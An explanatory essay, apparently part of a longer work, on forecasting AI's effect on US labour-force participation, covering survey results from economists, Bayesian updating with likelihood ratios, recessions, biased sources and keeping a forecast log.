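The economists disagreed with one another much more than the groups did, mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. In the forecasts for 2050, a quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent lowers the participation forecast by only 0.4 percentage points, because participation under rapid progress is only three points below the average for the other two scenarios. But when the economists had to assume rapid progress, a quarter expected participation of 50 per cent or less and another quarter expected 60 per cent or more.

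Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance of the forecasts into its sources. For participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 40 per cent, and disagreement about whether progress will be rapid accounts for 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own answers.

The contrast is probably a little exaggerated. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which of the two will happen appear to disagree about effects. Economists may also have pictured different machines when they read the same description. The researchers think this matters little, because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots.

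Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet the median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 55.0 per cent in both surveys, and the second panel's overall forecast was slightly higher, at 60.0 per cent against 58.3. This fits the finding that expecting faster AI progress has little effect on an economist's jobs forecast, though the panels were mostly different people, so the comparison does not show anyone changing their mind.

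### From three forecasts to one

To turn the three conditional forecasts into one, multiply each by the probability of its scenario and add the results:

0.39 × 59.2 + 0.47 × 57.0 + 0.14 × 55.0 = 57.6 per cent

When Karger and colleagues asked economists directly for their overall forecast, the median was 58.3 per cent. The two figures are close, but they need not match exactly, because this sum works for averages and these are medians.

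Suppose a forecaster is sure that participation will be 50 per cent if AI progresses rapidly and 60 per cent if it doesn't, and gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. The weighted average is 58.6 per cent, but the forecaster's median is 60 because that outcome has an 86 per cent chance. The survey's medians for different scenarios may also come from different economists.

The sum still helps forecasters check their own thinking. A forecaster whose direct forecast is lower than all three conditional ones has made a mistake. Karger and colleagues tested the answers for such contradictions and gave people a chance to correct them.

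### When AI improves faster than expected

The researchers stopped collecting survey answers in February 2026, seven months before AI, by Todd's account, seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Forecasters who start from the survey's probabilities should therefore update them.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each scenario. The forecaster first estimates how likely the new evidence would be if the scenario were true, then multiplies that estimate by the scenario's old probability. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

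Suppose an AI system, working alone, invents a better battery material in a month, when a human team would have needed years. A forecaster judges that such a result had a 10 per cent chance of appearing by now if progress is slow, 40 per cent if it is moderate and 80 per cent if it is rapid. These likelihoods are invented, and only their proportions affect the updated forecast, so the values 1, 4 and 8 would give the same result.

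| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the result | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Product | 0.039 | 0.188 | 0.112 | 0.339 |
| New probability (product ÷ 0.339) | 12% | 55% | 33% | 100% |

The chance of rapid progress has more than doubled, but the participation forecast falls only from 57.6 to 56.6 per cent. That drop is still about 2.7 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The forecast changes so little, even after a result that would have been major news, because the economists' conditional forecasts are only a few points apart.

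The risk of an extreme outcome grows faster. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers and found about a 14 per cent chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050 if progress is rapid. If we assume a 2 per cent chance in the other two scenarios, the overall chance rises from 3.7 per cent before the battery result to 6 per cent after it. A forecaster who reported only the central figure would leave out this increase, which is the more important part of the revision.

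### A weak signal from the labour market

Evidence about jobs bears more directly on AI's effect on work, but most of it is weak. We can measure the strength of a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that AI is already causing technological unemployment across the American economy. New payroll data then show young workers in exposed jobs falling further behind. The forecaster thinks this had a 70 per cent chance of happening if AI is causing such unemployment, and a 50 per cent chance if it is not, because high interest rates or a surplus of graduates could produce the same data. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.

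The quickest way to use the ratio is with odds. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.4 to 9, and 1.4 ÷ 10.4 is 13.5 per cent. The forecaster would need seven independent signals of the same strength to get above 50 per cent.

If the gap had narrowed instead, the ratio would have been 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the belief would have dropped to 6.3 per cent. The forecaster had a 52 per cent chance of seeing the gap widen and a 48 per cent chance of seeing it narrow, so the average of the two possible results, weighted by those chances, is 0.52 × 13.5 + 0.48 × 6.3, or 10 per cent, the same as the starting belief. This average always equals the starting belief, so anyone who knows in advance that the next report will raise their estimate, whatever it contains, should have raised it already.

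It is therefore best to choose the likelihoods before the data arrive. Here is what the same forecaster might write down, again with invented figures:

| Signal | Likelihood if AI is causing technological unemployment | Likelihood if not | Belief if the signal appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs fall further behind within a year | 0.7 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 6.3% |
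| Experienced workers in exposed jobs start losing them, without a recession | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Exposed jobs lost in a recession are still missing three years into the recovery | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 2.7% |

A deadline also stops forecasters from treating a failed forecast as merely delayed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs regards the layoffs as delayed and expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last one more year. That is a fair forecast because we can check it at the end of 2027. Sceptics instead think bosses keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, forecasters could keep postponing the predicted layoffs by another year indefinitely.

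### Allowing for a recession

The business cycle has misled more forecasters in this record than anything else. Likelihood ratios make the correction explicit, because a recession changes how much a rise in unemployment can tell us about AI. Suppose unemployment goes up by two percentage points in a year:

| | Likelihood if AI is causing technological unemployment | Likelihood if not | Ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
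|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a recession | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 11% |
| Without a recession | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 62.5% |

The figures are invented, but any sensible ones would show a similar contrast. Unemployment rises in a recession whether or not machines are replacing workers, so the rise is almost worthless as evidence that they are. Jobs that do not come back after the recession are stronger evidence.

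The next recession may make AI's effect on jobs particularly hard to judge. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists see little risk of a recession soon, most often expect the next one to start in 2029 or later, and think a collapse in AI-related spending would be the likely cause. The largest data-centre companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026. If they stopped spending, builders, chip makers and their suppliers would lay people off, and newspapers could truthfully report that AI had raised unemployment. But those workers would have lost their jobs because investment fell, not because machines had replaced them. If the spending collapsed because customers had found AI disappointing, the recession would be evidence that AI was replacing fewer people than investors had hoped.

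A forecaster can prepare by making two forecasts for each date, one with a recession and one without. According to Econbrowser, a collapse in AI spending might be hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up between a third and a half of the main American share index. The forecaster can still choose between the two forecasts without settling what caused the recession.

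### Interested speakers and repeated evidence

When the head of an AI company says that AI will transform work, the statement is evidence only to the extent that they would be less likely to say it if it were false. Because the claim advertises the product either way, they might make it with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.13, which raises a 10 per cent belief in the claim to 11 per cent. An economist with no stake in the answer might make the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, and their statement would raise the same belief to 25 per cent.

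By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, like the robot maker Engelberger's doubts in the 1980s about how fast robots would spread. But a speaker's interest is not always clear. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, as writing that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". His statement is more informative than if he had repeated his chief executive's warnings, but a company may also benefit from calming the public.

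Evidence should be discounted less when others can check it. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for an institute that belongs to Anthropic, but they also published their model as an online tool, so a reader who distrusts an assumption can change it and see how the results differ.

Counting the same evidence twice is an easier mistake to make. The Stanford payroll study, for example, has produced three headline figures. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.4 for each would go from 10 to 23 per cent on largely one set of records. A second study should be judged by how likely its result was *given the first*. If a new paper uses the same payroll records, the probability that it agrees might be 0.95 if AI is displacing workers and 0.90 if it is not. The ratio is 1.06, which raises a 13.5 per cent belief to 14.1. A study of another country,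 using different records and a different measure of exposure, would justify a ratio much closer to 1.4.

Forecasts can also be correlated. Sixty economists who have read the same papers provide less information than sixty who formed their opinions independently. Karger and colleagues suspect that their respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical charts in the survey.

### Keeping a log

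With a log, forecasters need not rely on memory, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee had to for their old view of driverless cars. Each entry needs a date, the old probability, the signal, the likelihood ratio and the new probability. These invented entries bring together the examples so far:

| Date | Belief before | Signal | Ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10% | Young workers in exposed jobs fall further behind | 1.4 | 13.5% |
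| March 2027 | 13.5% | A second paper uses the same records | 1.06 | 14.1% |
| June 2027 | 14.1% | The head of an AI company warns of job losses | 1.13 | 15.6% |
| December 2027 | 15.6% | Unemployment rises two points in a recession | 1.14 | 17.4% |

A forecaster who saw the same four pieces of news but made none of the corrections would have counted the second paper as new evidence, treated the executive as disinterested and ignored the recession when interpreting the rise in unemployment. The ratios would have been 1.4, 1.4, 3 and 15, and the belief would have reached 91 per cent by the end of the year.

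The labour economist Guy Berger has started a record of this kind. *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) is a dated list of opinions that he intends to revisit, update and evaluate. He is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as severe as in 2009–13 and longer-lasting. He also expects severe disruption for particular workers, and thinks the business cycle will continue to drive overall unemployment.

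The definition makes the list much easier to check than most opinions on the subject. A deadline and a probability would make it easier still, because "reasonably confident" could mean 70 per cent or 95 per cent. If mass unemployment did arrive, a 70 per cent forecast against it would get a Brier score of 0.49, and a 95 per cent forecast would get 0.90.

Karger and colleagues also have a kind of log, made up of several hundred people's dated forecasts. They plan to compare these forecasts with what happens, to see whether AI experts or economists better understood the economy of 2030.

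### If AI has no precedent

This arithmetic may seem to imply more knowledge than anyone has. If AI becomes able to do nearly everything people do, we have no earlier case to learn from. The base rate for mass unemployment ranges from 5 to 50 per cent, depending on which episodes we count as similar. The starting probability is therefore largely a choice, and multiplying it by invented likelihoods does not make it less arbitrary.

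Expert opinion is not a reliable substitute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, compares two large surveys of researchers taken a year apart. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Nothing that happened in a single year could justify a 48-year shift if the first estimate had been good.

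Economic models have a related weakness. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, argues that economists' methods work best when the structure of the labour market is stable, and that their predictions can depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. It proposes combining these methods with machine-learning methods that detect when old patterns no longer hold, and with simulations of conditions nobody has yet observed. Such simulations would still need to be tested against real-world evidence.

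The survey gives the sceptic some support. When asked to imagine AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the median economist forecast growth, participation and inequality that all have some parallel in the past century. The economists may be right that economies change slowly, or they may be relying too heavily on the past to forecast something unlike it.

Some economists who share these doubts prefer to describe scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Korinek and colleagues do this for 2030, using a model in which the user sets how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarises the three cases:

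| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks for which AI is used | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Gain in GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| Unemployment rate | Little changed | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme case, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 6 per cent unemployment in 2030 even with rapid progress, half the overall rate in the extreme case. Their forecast was lower partly because they expected slower adoption.

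Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the muted data so far fit both the modest scenario and the very beginning of the extreme one. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. A calm labour market in 2026 therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's forecast. Their model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and advances in robotics, so reality could fall outside all three scenarios.

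Even when a forecast gives no probabilities, a student choosing whether to train as an accountant, or a government deciding how much to set aside for unemployment benefits, has to treat some futures as likelier than others. Unless they state probabilities, nobody can see what they assumed, just as nobody could tell from the open letter of July 2026 how likely its signatories thought mass displacement was.

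The better response to the lack of precedent is to find out which of the invented numbers most affect the forecast. In the battery material example, the median economist expects 55 per cent participation under rapid progress. Replacing that with 40 per cent, which is below the survey's range but not absurd if machines can do almost everything, makes the forecast 55.5 per cent before the battery result and 51.6 per cent after it. The same news now lowers the forecast by almost four points instead of one, or by more than 10 million people instead of 2.7 million.

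So the forecast depends much more on what rapid AI would do to employment than on the exact likelihoods, and history is least useful for estimating that effect. It is more useful for the other parts, because firms have bought new machines, trained staff, faced regulators and cut jobs in recessions many times before. A forecaster can use that experience until there is evidence that AI has changed the pattern.

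It is also sensible to keep some probability, perhaps 10 per cent, for a future that fits none of the scenarios. The survey did not offer that choice, since respondents had to say which description came closest. The results are best rounded, because no one can be more precise about participation in 2050 than "between 50 and 65 per cent, probably in the high fifties". The decimals are still worth keeping in the log, where they show whether each piece of evidence raised or lowered the estimate.
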